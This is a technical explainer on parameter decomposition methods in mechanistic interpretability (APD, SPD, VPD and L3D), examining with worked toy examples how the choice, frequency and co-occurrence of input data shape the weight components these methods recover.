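# How the choice of data shapes the components found by parameter decomposition

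## What parameter decomposition does and where it uses data

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods that split a trained neural network's weights into a sum of parts. The weights, or parameters, are the many numbers that the network's behaviour depends on. A training procedure adjusts them step by step until the network does its task well, but looking at them doesn't show how the network arrives at an answer. The methods aim to find parts that each do one job, with only a few needed for any single input. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out from a network's internals what procedure it has learned. To find out whether a part matters, the methods run the network on inputs that someone has to choose, and the parts that come out may depend on that choice.

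### Weight matrices and rank-one matrices

A network holds information about its input as vectors (lists of numbers) called activations. A weight matrix $W$ is a table of numbers that turns one such vector $x$ into another, $y = Wx$. Each entry of $y$ is a weighted sum of the entries of $x$, and each row of $W$ lists the weights for one of those sums. The network applies nonlinear functions between the matrices, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. A language model is a network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and it applies the same matrices at every position. Even in a model considered tiny today, a single matrix can have 3,072 rows and 768 columns, or about 2.4 million weights.

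The simplest matrix that does anything at all has rank one. To build one, take two vectors $U$ and $V$ and multiply every entry of the first with every entry of the second; the usual notation for the resulting table is $UV^\top$. Applied to an input it gives

$$UV^\top x = U\,(V^\top x).$$

The bracket is a single number measuring how strongly $x$ points along $V$, and the output is $U$ scaled by that number. Researchers therefore say that a rank-one matrix reads one direction and writes another. The explainer *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* (2025) points out that this is a tight restriction, because the output can only lie along $U$, whatever the input. Every other matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices, and the rank of a matrix is the smallest number of them needed.

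Parameter decomposition splits the weights because the units that a network's architecture supplies, such as neurons and layers, tend to take part in several unrelated jobs each. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that a neuron-by-neuron account would be perfectly accurate, but it would be needlessly long and would not divide the network into its natural parts. Many researchers have decomposed the activations instead, looking for directions that are active on recognisable topics. The interpretability company Goodfire objects that such methods reveal a good deal about the structure of the dataset and less about the computation, since they treat each layer's weights, where the computation is, as a black box. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may be stored across several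 neurons in several layers, but one direction in the space of all the weights should carry it. Removing the weights along that direction should change the output only where the network uses the fact.

The difficulty is that a matrix does not come with its parts marked. Take the smallest interesting case, the two-by-two matrix that returns its input unchanged. One can write it as

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

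or equally well as

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and in infinitely many other ways. All four parts have rank one and both sums are exact. Now suppose that only one of the two input numbers is ever different from zero. Under the first split each input needs one part, and the other part contributes nothing; under the second split every input needs both. Suppose instead that the two numbers always have the same size, with equal or opposite signs. Then the second split needs one part per input and the first needs two. The weights are identical in the two cases, and only the inputs favour one split over the other.

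Some procedures do pick a split from the weights alone. The best known is singular value decomposition, which requires the directions to be at right angles to one another and so gives one answer for most matrices. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, describe the early work that used it on network weights as limited in interpretability. More generally, they argue for looking beyond the weights because a weight matrix has many decompositions, and the weights do not specify which of them the model uses on the activations that occur in it.

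### Four requirements

If many splits are possible, a method needs a standard for a good one. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, ask four things of the parts:

1. They sum to the network's original weights.
2. On any particular input, as few of them as possible matter for the output.
3. On any particular input, one can remove the parts that do not matter in any combination, wholly or partly, and the output stays the same.
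4. Each part involves as little computational machinery as possible.

The first ties the parts to this network rather than to another network that behaves the same way. The fourth rules out the trivial solution of treating the whole network as a single part.

The third requirement is that the output stays the same whichever of the unimportant parts are removed, not only when all of them are. If two parts push the output equally far in opposite directions, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone does, so both must count as important. Bushnaq and colleagues use a deliberately silly decomposition to show what would be allowed without this requirement. For each text in the dataset, it has a separate part that reproduces the network's output on that text and counts as important only there. One leftover part makes the sum exact. Every input then needs exactly one part, but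 the result is a lookup table of the dataset that one could construct without looking inside the network. The third requirement rules it out because the output on one text would have to stay the same when any selection of the parts made for other texts is left in place.

Two of the four requirements mention inputs, and their wording has changed. Braun and colleagues asked for as few parts as possible to replicate the network's behaviour "on its training distribution", whereas the 2026 version refers to any particular input. But no computer can check every text that a language model might receive, so in practice the newer method also uses samples from a dataset.

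Parameter decomposition assumes, as Bushnaq and colleagues state, that a typical network does not use all of its mechanisms on every input. A mechanism is a piece of the computation the network has learned, and the parts found by the method are meant to capture these mechanisms. In the LessWrong discussion of the announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one of the developers granted that the method would have trouble separating circuits if many in the same layer were active at every position of every prompt. Whether a circuit is always active depends on the set of inputs, however. A circuit for closing brackets may be inactive through most English prose but active on almost every line of a collection of Python files.

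### From attribution to adversarial ablation

Braun and colleagues at Apollo Research introduced the first of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. They made each part as large as the whole network and kept, for each input, the parts with the highest attribution, a gradient-based estimate of how much a part contributes to the output. This required a lot of memory, and the user had to choose in advance how many parts to keep. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) replaced the large parts with rank-one pieces of single matrices. It also replaced the attributions with a learned prediction of how far each part can be removed, tested by removing parts at random. Both methods were tested on toy models, networks so small that the right answer is known beforehand. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), from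 May 2026, adds removals chosen to do the most damage and a penalty on parts that are used too often. It was the first method to decompose a complete language model, which had four layers and 67 million parameters. The decomposition covers the 28 million parameters outside the model's vocabulary tables.

Two variants have appeared since. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) looks only for the parts that process a chosen set of inputs. It describes APD, SPD and VPD as "full-data" methods, trained on a dataset meant to represent everything the model normally receives. Cao and colleagues decompose one matrix at a time and judge the parts by that matrix's output rather than the network's final prediction, which has let them decompose single matrices of an eight-billion-parameter model. Their method also averages over a large body of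 text. VPD is worth describing in detail because its successors reuse many of its techniques and its loss function shows the role of the data most clearly.

### How VPD works

VPD starts by writing every weight matrix as a sum. For matrix number $l$,

$$W^l=\sum_{c=1}^{C}U^l_c\,(V^l_c)^\top+\Delta^l .$$

Each rank-one term is a subcomponent, and the method has to find its vectors $U$ and $V$. The last term, the residual component $\Delta^l$, is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents don't account for, so the first requirement holds exactly throughout training. A component is a group of subcomponents, possibly from several matrices, that carry out one mechanism together.

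The number of subcomponents $C$ may exceed the rank of the matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues set $C$ to 3,072 for the matrix with 3,072 rows and 768 columns, whose rank is at most 768, and the total over all 24 matrices was 38,912. They provided more subcomponents than the rank because networks can represent more features in a vector than it has entries. A standard toy model stores five features in two numbers, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. The sensible decomposition of its matrices has five subcomponents, one per feature. Two would be enough to sum to each matrix, but most inputs would then need both.

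Next, VPD estimates which subcomponents matter at each position of each text. Measuring this directly would require trying every combination of removals, so VPD trains a second network, the causal importance network, to predict it. For each subcomponent $c$ at position $t$ of text $b$, this network outputs a number $g^l_{b,t,c}$ between 0 and 1, where 0 means that removing the subcomponent to any degree should not change the model's output, and 1 means that the subcomponent has to stay. The residual component has importance 0 by definition, since it should contain nothing that the model's output depends on.

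The importance network takes the activations that enter all 24 matrices, 27,648 numbers per position, and passes them through eight transformer layers of its own. It has more than half a billion weights, calculated from the published dimensions, compared with 28 million in the matrices it helps decompose. SPD used one tiny network per subcomponent, which received only the number $V^\top x$ for that subcomponent.

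The importances then set limits on how much of each subcomponent the method removes (removal, whole or partial, is what the literature calls ablation). A mask $m$ multiplies each subcomponent:

$$m^l_{b,t,c}=g^l_{b,t,c}+\left(1-g^l_{b,t,c}\right)r^l_{b,t,c},\qquad 0\le r^l_{b,t,c}\le 1 .$$

With $g=1$ the mask is 1 whatever the value of $r$. With $g=0$ it can be anything from 0 to 1. A subcomponent of importance 0.3 keeps at least three tenths of its strength, and with $r=0.5$ it keeps 0.65 of it. The masked subcomponents and the masked residual add up to a new matrix,

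$$W'^l_{b,t}(r)=\sum_{c}m^l_{b,t,c}\,U^l_c\,(V^l_c)^\top+m^l_{b,t,\Delta}\,\Delta^l ,$$

which takes the place of $W^l$ at that position. The ideal, a direct translation of the third requirement, is that the model's output stays practically the same for every permitted choice of $r$. That is infinitely many choices, and VPD approximates them by two kinds of sample.

Training adjusts the vectors $U$ and $V$ and the importance network together, so as to make a weighted sum of five terms small:

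$$\mathcal L_{\text{VPD}}=\beta_1\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}+\beta_2\mathcal L_{\text{stoch}}+\beta_3\mathcal L_{\text{imp}}+\beta_4\mathcal L_{\text{freq}}+\beta_5\mathcal L_{\Delta}.$$

The first two are reconstruction losses. Write $f(x_b\mid W)$ for the original model's predictions on text $x_b$ and $f(x_b\mid W'_b(r))$ for its predictions with the masked matrices. Let $D$ be the KL divergence, a measure of how much two predicted probability distributions differ, which is zero when they are the same. With a batch of $B$ texts,

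$$\mathcal L_{\text{stoch}}=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}D\big(f(x_b\mid W),\,f(x_b\mid W'_b(r))\big),\qquad r\ \text{drawn uniformly from}\ [0,1],$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}=\max_{r}\ \frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}D\big(f(x_b\mid W),\,f(x_b\mid W'_b(r))\big).$$

The two losses differ only in how $r$ is chosen. The stochastic loss draws it at random once per training step. The adversarial loss uses a separate optimiser to search for the values that push the output furthest from the original, because random draws rarely include the worst combinations. For both losses, the code masks only a random selection of the 24 matrices at each step.

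On their own the reconstruction losses would be happy with an importance of 1 for everything, in which case the method would remove nothing. Two sparsity losses push the other way. The importance-minimality loss averages the importances over the $T$ positions of each of the $B$ texts:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{imp}}=\frac1{BT}\sum_{b,t}\sum_{l,c}\big|g^l_{b,t,c}\big|^p .$$

Bushnaq and colleagues lower the exponent $p$ steadily from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the loss at the start and about 0.76 at the end, nearly as much as an importance of 1, so the loss comes to resemble a count of the subcomponents in use.

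The frequency-minimality loss multiplies the same quantity by a factor that grows with how often the subcomponent matters in the batch:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{freq}}=\frac1{BT}\sum_{b,t}\sum_{l,c}\big|g^l_{b,t,c}\big|^p\,\log_2\!\Big(1+\sum_{b',t'}\big|g^l_{b',t',c}\big|^p\Big).$$

The frequency loss serves the fourth requirement. A single rank-one matrix can sometimes hold the weights of two unrelated circuits that are never active at the same time, and the importance loss does not favour separating them. For example, a batch of 64 texts of 512 tokens, the size used for the language model, has 32,768 positions. A subcomponent that matters fully at half of them adds 0.5 to the importance loss, and so do two subcomponents that each matter fully at a quarter of them. The frequency loss is $0.5\times14=7$ for the single subcomponent and $2\times0.25\times13=6.5$ for the pair. The difference is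 deliberately small, but it favours the split. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the frequency loss is one possible stand-in for simplicity and perhaps not the best.

The fifth term keeps the leftovers small. With $N$ for the total number of weights under decomposition,

$$\mathcal L_{\Delta}=\frac1N\sum_{l}\sum_{i,j}\big(\Delta^l_{i,j}\big)^2=\frac1N\sum_{l}\sum_{i,j}\Big(W^l_{i,j}-\sum_{c}U^l_{i,c}V^l_{j,c}\Big)^2 .$$

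### Where the data enters

*Making sense of parameter space decomposition* explains the role of the data by analogy with a bicycle. To find the bicycle's mechanisms, you remove one piece at a time in every situation the bicycle encounters, note whether the ride changes, and group the pieces that matter in the same situations. These situations correspond to the dataset. If they don't include riding after dark, the test can't distinguish the lamp from a piece that does nothing.

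In VPD the texts $x_b$ enter first through the average in the two reconstruction losses. If a subcomponent affects the model's output only on texts outside the dataset, removing it doesn't raise these losses. If it affects the output on one text in a thousand, the error from removing it has a weight of about a thousandth in the average. A subcomponent acts on the model only through the number $V^\top x$, so the losses also constrain it only along directions in which the activations vary. Vigouroux and Sharkey observe that on a narrow dataset the activations fill only a small part of the space they occupy on general text, and that the subcomponents are arbitrary in the directions outside that part.

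These losses compare the model with an altered copy of itself, so they need no correct answers. They can be computed on any text, including Python files, a single sentence or random strings, not just the text the model was trained on. Bushnaq and colleagues ran the decomposition for 400,000 steps on the Pile, a large public collection of text on which they had also trained the model. This used about 13 billion tokens, about a quarter of the number used to train the model.

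The adversarial loss also depends on the data. Its optimiser searches for damaging values of $r$, keeping one set of values from batch to batch and improving it on each, so the subcomponents learn to withstand attacks that work on this dataset. If the dataset lacks some kind of text, the optimiser may never find a combination of removals that would ruin the model's handling of that text.

Both sparsity losses also average over the positions in the batch, so which decomposition they penalize least depends on the data. In the two-by-two example, these losses are where the inputs determine which split is favored. The frequency loss depends on the proportions of different texts as well as on which texts are present. For example, a subcomponent for German grammar is used rarely in a mostly English dataset and often in a German one, which changes both its penalty and the gain from dividing it further.

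The importance network, which predicts each importance $g$, is also trained only on activations that the decomposition data produce in the model, so it has to extrapolate on a different kind of text. Changing the data can therefore change the subcomponents themselves, the vectors $U$ and $V$, or only the predictions of when they matter. A list of active subcomponents is not enough to tell which has happened.

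The data also determine which subcomponents the analysis counts after training. Bushnaq and colleagues call a subcomponent alive if its causal importance, averaged over the data, exceeds $10^{-6}$, and 9,972 of the 38,912 are alive. A subcomponent that is fully important at only one token in two million falls below this threshold, even if it is essential there. It would be well above the threshold if the same kind of passage made up one per cent of the dataset. The exact threshold probably matters little, because when Bushnaq and colleagues sort subcomponents by average importance, they typically find a sharp drop between the ones in use and the rest. But which side of the drop a subcomponent falls on still depends on the chosen texts.

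How researchers group and label the live subcomponents also depends on the dataset. The procedure that groups subcomponents into components counts how often two of them matter at the same position, and two that always matter together in one collection of text may matter separately in another. A language model writes a short label for each subcomponent based on up to 30 passages from the dataset in which that subcomponent is active.

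Of the five loss terms, only the penalty on the size of $\Delta$ uses no data. It compares the weights with the sum of the subcomponents and involves no text at all. The language model decomposition even began with 400 steps on this term alone. Its coefficient is ten million, against one half for each of the reconstruction losses, and at the end of training it supplied about 24 of the total loss of 24.6. One might conclude that the weights do most of the work of fixing the parts and the data very little. That would be a mistake, because the penalty is equally content with every split that adds up. If the columns of $\mathbf U$ and $\mathbf V$ hold the vectors of one exact split, then for any invertible matrix $A$

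$$W=\mathbf U\mathbf V^\top=(\mathbf UA)(A^{-1}\mathbf V^\top),$$

and the split on the right, made of quite different rank-one matrices, has a penalty of zero as well. The rank-one form and the number of slots narrow the field without any help from data, and the random starting values have some influence on where training ends up. Among the loss terms, though, every preference for one exact split over another comes from the four that run on inputs.

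Whether this is a problem depends on what the parts are. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest running VPD on a subset of the data to save computation, and expect it to recover "only the subcomponents relevant to that subset". On that view, the mechanisms are already in the weights, and the data only determine which ones are found. Vigouroux and Sharkey expect that the ordinary method, run by itself on a narrow set of inputs, would find parts that reproduce the model's outputs on those inputs but are otherwise underdetermined. In that case, changing the data can change the parts themselves, and not just which of them are found. In the two-by-two matrix example, the inputs fully determine the parts. A trained network may differ, because the nonlinear functions and further layers after each matrix also limit what can be removed without changing the output, and because training may have divided the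 weights into parts that any reasonable set of texts would reveal. The question is whether the same method, applied to the same network, would have found different parts with different inputs.

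## Attribution, ablation and loss gradients as measures of importance

Every parameter decomposition method has to estimate which parts of a network matter for a given input. Because there are too many combinations of parts to try removing them all, APD estimates the effect of a removal from gradients, while SPD and VPD test a sample of actual removals. A fourth method, local loss landscape decomposition (L3D), identifies changes to the weights that would move the output towards the output for some other input. These measures can give different results for the same part on the same input, and they use the data in different ways.

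### Gradient attribution in APD

The gradient of an output with respect to a weight is the rate at which the output changes when the weight changes slightly. Braun and colleagues multiply these rates by the weights that a part contains. Write $f_o(x,\theta^*)$ for output number $o$ of the original network, with weights $\theta^*$, on input $x$. Let $d_L$ be the number of outputs and $P_c$ the part in question. Its attribution is

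$$A_c(x)=\Big[\frac{1}{d_L}\sum_{o}\big(P_c\cdot\nabla_\theta f_o(x,\theta^*)\big)^2\Big]^{1/2}.$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta f_o$ contains the rate at which output $o$ changes with each weight. Its dot product with $P_c$, which multiplies each rate by the matching weight in $P_c$ and adds the products, is a linear estimate of how much output $o$ would fall if $P_c$ were removed. Squaring the estimates before averaging them keeps increases in one output from cancelling decreases in another.

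APD then keeps the $k$ parts with the highest attributions, adds them up, and trains the parts so that this reduced network reproduces the original output. Since some inputs need more parts than others, Braun and colleagues apply the limit to a whole batch (batch top-k). With 256 inputs and $k=1.28$, they keep the largest 328 or so attributions across the batch, so one input may get three parts and another none. A part with an attribution of 0.5 on some input is active there if the batch's cut-off is 0.4, but inactive if the other inputs have enough large attributions to push the cut-off to 0.6.

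The value of $k$, the average number of parts APD allows per input, affects the parts it finds. In one of Braun and colleagues' toy models, 50 neurons compute 100 simple functions, one for each of 100 input numbers. Each number is nonzero, or active, with probability 0.01, so an average input activates one function. The number of active functions in a batch of 256 inputs varies around 256 with a standard deviation of about 16. With $k=1$, a batch has 256 places for parts, which is too few for roughly half of all batches, and APD produced more parts that computed two functions each. With $k=1.28$, batches almost never run short of places, but most have some left over, and APD spread some functions over several parts. When Braun and colleagues allowed only one part for inputs with a single active number, the error was large for a fair number of the functions. In a two-layer version of the model,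 limiting the parts to rank one in each layer removed the trade-off, because a rank-one matrix could not hold two of these functions.

The right value of $k$ thus depends on the data as well as the network. If the same numbers were active twice as often, a batch would need about 512 places, and $k=1.28$ would again push APD towards merging functions.

### Loss gradients in L3D

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, decompose the gradients and leave the weights themselves whole. For an input $x_i$ they compute

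$$\nabla_W D\big(f(x_i,W),\,f(x_r,W_0)\big)\Big|_{W=W_0},$$

where $W_0$ stands for the network's actual weights, $D$ measures how far two outputs differ, and $f(x_r,W_0)$ is a reference output. L3D learns a set of directions in the space of all the weights, chosen so that a few of them approximately add up to this gradient for any pair of inputs. It needs a reference because the difference between an output and itself is already as small as it can be, which makes its gradient zero.

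The reference output also comes from the data. For each input, L3D uses the network's output on another input picked at random from the same minibatch. Chrisman and colleagues also considered a uniform output, which would favour directions that make outputs unusually high or low, and the average output, which might not resemble any output the network gives. They did not compare the three rigorously, but all seemed to work in early trials on toy models.

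For squared error, the gradient comes to

$$2\sum_o\big(f_o(x_i)-f_o(x_r)\big)\,\frac{\partial f_o(x_i)}{\partial W}.$$

The derivative depends on $x_i$ alone, much as in APD. The bracket weights each output by how much its value differs between the two inputs. If an output has the same value on every input in a dataset, its bracket is always zero, so L3D finds no direction for the computation that produces it, even if every input uses that computation. If inputs with a different value for that output are added, L3D also finds the computation on the original inputs. L3D then keeps only the largest tenth of the directions' strengths across a batch, so, as in APD, whether a direction counts for an input depends on the other inputs in the batch.

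The toy results are good on the question of which directions L3D finds, and more mixed on how well those directions account for the gradients:

| Toy network | What L3D found | Error in reconstructing the gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Stores 5 features in 2 numbers | One direction per feature | 19% |
| Computes 10 weighted sums of 10 inputs through 5 hidden numbers | One direction per input | 6.4% |
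| Squares each of 5 inputs, using 4 hidden layers | One direction per input | 32% |

In the second network, Chrisman and colleagues estimated the coefficients of the sums from the directions, and the squared correlation with the true coefficients was 0.92. They attribute much of the 32% to their own settings. Keeping a tenth of five directions leaves an average of half a direction per input, which is too few to reconstruct much. In a further toy network, inputs came in groups of five that were always active or inactive together, and L3D found directions for groups rather than single inputs.

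In the L3D experiments, moving the weights along one direction at a time mostly changed the outputs that belonged to that direction. This held even in the squaring network, where the nonlinear relation between weights and outputs gave reason to expect trouble. Still, the percentage errors measure only how well L3D reproduces gradients. L3D does not require its directions to sum to the weights, and a low error does not establish that removing the remaining directions is safe.

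### Two parallel paths

A small example shows where gradients and removals part ways. Let a network compute

$$y=\min(1,\;2x+2x)$$

for $x$ between 0 and 1. The two terms come from two parallel paths with a weight of 2 each, and the minimum caps the output at 1. Suppose a decomposition has one part for each path.

| $x$ | Output | Attribution of each path | Change on removing one path | Change on removing both |
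|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Below $x=0.25$, the output stays under the cap. Its gradient with respect to either weight is $x$, and multiplying by the weight gives $2x$, which is exactly how much the output falls when that path is removed. Between 0.25 and 0.5, the output sits at the cap, so a slight change to either weight has no effect and the gradient is zero, but removing either path lowers the output to $2x$. Above 0.5, either path reaches the cap alone, so removing one doesn't change the output.

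Suppose the network also has a third part that always changes a different output by 0.1, and that attribution estimates this effect correctly. Even with the network fixed, the ranking of the parts depends on the distribution of $x$. If $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 0.25, each path averages 0.25 on both measures and ranks above the third part. If $x$ is spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.5, each path still averages 0.25 by single removals but scores 0 by attribution, so single removals rank the paths above the third part and attribution ranks them below it. If $x$ is always above 0.5, both measures rank the paths below the third part.

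The literature on attribution calls this problem saturation. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) borrows a single-path example from earlier work, in which a function rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, even though the input clearly made the difference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the example of a smooth function whose gradient is only 0.034 once it has climbed to 0.993, and concludes that any purely local measure is vulnerable. Both works concern attribution to inputs, but the arithmetic is the same for weights. Braun and colleagues expected attention, the mechanism that spreads a limited amount of weight over earlier tokens, to cause trouble in language models because its gradients become tiny when nearly all of the weight is on one token. In APD, saturation can do more than produce a wrong ranking. APD normally takes the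 gradient in the original network, so where that gradient is zero, no part can have a positive attribution, however the parts are chosen.

One remedy they suggest is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over a range of weights. At $x=0.3$, averaging the gradient as one path's weight grows from 0 to 2 and then multiplying by 2 gives the correct 0.4. L3D's random references, which Chrisman and colleagues hope will average out irregularities in how the loss depends on the weights, don't help here because the gradient is zero for every reference when $x$ is above 0.25. Below 0.25, the gradients for the two weights are always equal, so a single direction that changes both weights together accounts for them fully, and L3D would not need to separate the paths.

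Removing one path at a time also fails to show the paths' importance above $x=0.5$, where removing either path leaves the output unchanged but removing both takes it to zero. In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) constructs a similar situation in an idealised network with several redundant contributions. Deleting any one of them leaves the network's decision unchanged, but replacing any one with its value on a second input flips the decision.

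SPD and VPD handle this case better because they remove parts in combination. With masks $m_1$ and $m_2$ on the paths, the output is $\min(1,2x(m_1+m_2))$. Above $x=0.25$ it stays at 1 for every permitted mask only if the causal importances satisfy

$$g_1+g_2\ge\frac{1}{2x}.$$

At $x=0.3$ the sum must be at least 1.67, so both paths must have nonzero importance. Below 0.25 both importances must be exactly 1. At $x=1$ a sum of 0.5 is enough, and the condition doesn't determine how to divide it, but VPD's importance loss does. With the exponent of 2 used at the start of training, the loss is lowest when each path gets 0.25. With the final exponent of 0.4, it is lowest when one path gets 0.5 and the other gets 0. The data don't determine which path gets the 0.5, so it depends on the random starting point. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) reports the same behaviour in image recognition, where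 a search for the smallest region that preserves the output tends to settle on one of two equally good patches.

If every $x$ in the dataset is above 0.5, one path can have zero importance on every input. Vigouroux and Sharkey worry that targeted decomposition could lose redundant mechanisms in this way. Including a few inputs below 0.25 would force the method to assign importance to both paths.

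### Random and adversarial ablation

Bushnaq and colleagues turned to ablating parts in combination in SPD, partly because gradient attributions often approximate a part's real effect poorly. They reasoned that random ablations test every combination with some probability, and one random draw per training step was enough in their toy models.

A random test measures the average case, however, and the worst case can be much worse. For example, 1,200 parts that an input doesn't really use might each add a little noise to an output, half of them $+0.01$ and half $-0.01$, so that together they cancel. If SPD scales each part by a random amount between 0 and 1, the output typically moves by about 0.1. An adversary that removes all the negative parts and keeps all the positive ones moves it by 6.

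Bushnaq and colleagues found this gap when they moved to language models. Without an adversarial loss in training, an optimiser could find ablations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents that made the reconstruction worse than random. A control decomposition, identical to the main one except that it lacked the adversarial loss, made worse predictions, especially when the unimportant subcomponents were almost fully removed.

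Adversarial training narrows the gap but doesn't close it. In the final decomposition, random ablations give a KL divergence from the original model of about 0.24. Adversarial ablations give 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. An importance of zero in this decomposition therefore means that a subcomponent can be ablated without much harm to the output when the adversary's search is fairly short. A longer search would still find combinations of ablations that ruin the output.

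Bushnaq and colleagues do not want a decomposition to have to withstand every adversary, however, because of cases like the 1,200 noisy parts. Theoretical models suggest that a network can hold more circuits than it has neurons, provided that few are in use at once and the noise from the idle ones stays small. An adversary free to choose a new ablation for every input could always make that noise add up. Nearly every circuit would then have to count as important on nearly every input, which would defeat the purpose of the decomposition.

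They address this by making the adversary use the same ablation on every input in a batch. The noise from an idle circuit may be positive on one text and negative on the next, so a selection tuned to the first text gains little on the second. In the example, suppose the signs are independent across inputs and the adversary maximizes the average output. With one input it can reach 6. With two it can reach an average of 3, by removing the parts that are negative on both. With ten thousand the best average is about 0.05. The effect of a real defect in the decomposition, such as a subcomponent that contributes to many outputs while its predicted importance is zero, does not shrink in this way.

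The restriction also fits how people use a decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology. That person would remove one fixed set of subcomponents and then use the edited model on many kinds of text, so an ablation that does harm only on the one text whose noise it happens to match is of little concern.

The evaluation applies this idea directly: the adversary chooses one value per subcomponent for a batch of 128 texts, starting afresh on each batch. Training uses an approximation that takes less compute. It keeps separate values for every place in the batch and carries them over to the next batch. New text fills those places each time, and the adversary makes only three small updates per batch, so it cannot tune its values closely to a single text. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this scheme is not principled, since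 the adversary might get stuck at poor values that no longer expose real defects.

When inputs share an ablation, the test is stricter the less the inputs vary. If the dataset is one prompt repeated, sharing does not restrict the adversary, which can fully exploit the noise on that prompt. VPD may then have to count subcomponents as important that it could safely ignore on broad text. Bushnaq and colleagues say that how much robustness is enough remains an open question. They suggest a practical standard based on which ablations a researcher might realistically perform, and on which inputs. By that standard, the intended use of the decomposition should guide the choice of data for the test.

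### How combined ablation excludes a lookup table

Removing parts in any combination is a demanding test, but without it a decomposition can look perfect while describing only its dataset. The lookup table described earlier is an example, with one invented part for each training input and a leftover part that makes the sum exact.

A network with one weight, $y=3x$, and two training inputs is enough to show the trick. Write the weight as

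$$3=3+3-3,$$

with the first part for the first input, the second for the second and the third as the leftover. On the first input, the first part alone gives the right answer, and so do all three together. A test that removes all the supposedly unimportant parts at once finds nothing wrong. But with the first two parts in place and the leftover removed, the output is $6x$, and with the first part and the leftover it is 0. The other two parts cannot be unimportant after all. Once the method has to count all three on every input, an honest decomposition with a single part of 3 is cheaper.

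Braun and colleagues had described a similar problem, in which the parts are expert networks for separate tasks and have nothing to do with the network under study. The remainder of the network's parameters is divided equally among them. They defined inactive parts as ones that can be removed partly and in any combination, but APD's training removes all the inactive parts together. After training the model with 100 functions, they tested the stricter condition by removing half of the parts at random, except those the input needed. The error usually stayed small, but it was larger when a removed part also held a piece of a function in use.

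The same condition allows findings from different inputs to be combined. Write $\theta_i$ for part number $i$, and suppose that the parts in a set $S_1$ explain the output on $x_1$ and those in $S_2$ explain it on $x_2$. If the unimportant parts really are harmless in any combination, then the two sets together still give the right output on both:

$$f\Big(x_1\,\Big|\sum_{i\in S_1\cup S_2}\theta_i\Big)\approx f\Big(x_1\,\Big|\sum_{i\in S_1}\theta_i\Big),$$

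and likewise for $x_2$. The lookup table fails here, since its two parts add up to a weight of 6. With a method that passes, researchers could in principle start from single inputs and build up to an account of the whole network.

The protection extends only to the inputs in the dataset, however. Take a network $y=3x_1+5x_2$ and a dataset whose only input is $(1,1)$, on which the output is 8. One can split the row of weights as

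$$(3,5)=(8,0)+(-5,5).$$

The second part contributes nothing on $(1,1)$, so removing any amount of it leaves the output at 8. The split passes every ablation test that this dataset allows, as do $(4,4)+(-1,1)$ and infinitely many other splits, each with one important part. Adding the input $(1,0)$ to the dataset is enough to rule the split out. On that input, the part $(8,0)$ gives 8 where the network gives 3, so the second part now contributes $-5$ and cannot be removed. The original row $(3,5)$, kept whole, still reproduces the network's output on both inputs with a single part.

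## Which inputs occur, how often, and together with what

In the last example, adding the single input $(1,0)$ ruled out infinitely many splits. The new input changed the dataset's support, which is the set of inputs that occur in it at least once. Two datasets with the same support can still differ in how often each input occurs and in co-occurrence, which is how often the network needs two particular mechanisms at the same position. Support, frequency and co-occurrence can all affect the parts that VPD finds, but through different terms of its loss.

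### Support

In its ideal form, the ablation test applies to each input separately, with no averaging. An input that occurs once imposes the same condition as one that occurs a million times, so the test depends only on which inputs occur, not on how often.

Some linear algebra shows what the test cannot detect. Take all the activation vectors that enter a weight matrix $W$ while the model processes the dataset, and let $S$ be their span, the set of all weighted sums of these vectors. The input vector of any subcomponent splits into a piece inside $S$ and a piece at right angles to it, $V=V_S+V_\perp$. For every activation $x$ in the dataset,

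$$UV^\top x=U\,(V_S^\top x+V_\perp^\top x)=U\,V_S^\top x,$$

since $V_\perp^\top x=0$. Changing $V_\perp$ therefore leaves the masked model's outputs as they were, and both reconstruction losses with them. The sparsity losses stay the same too, because the importance network reads only the original model's activations. So the data constrain how the subcomponents act on $S$ and leave everything else open.

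For example, suppose that a network consists of one two-by-two matrix and that its second input number is always zero. For any number $n$,

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2n\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1-2n\\0&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both parts have rank one and they sum exactly to the original matrix, so the penalty on the residual component is zero for every $n$. On an input $(s,0)$, the first part gives the correct output, $(2s,0)$, and the second part gives zero, so removing any amount of the second part leaves the output unchanged. The second column of the first part can be any multiple of the first column, since the only constraint on it is that the part has rank one.

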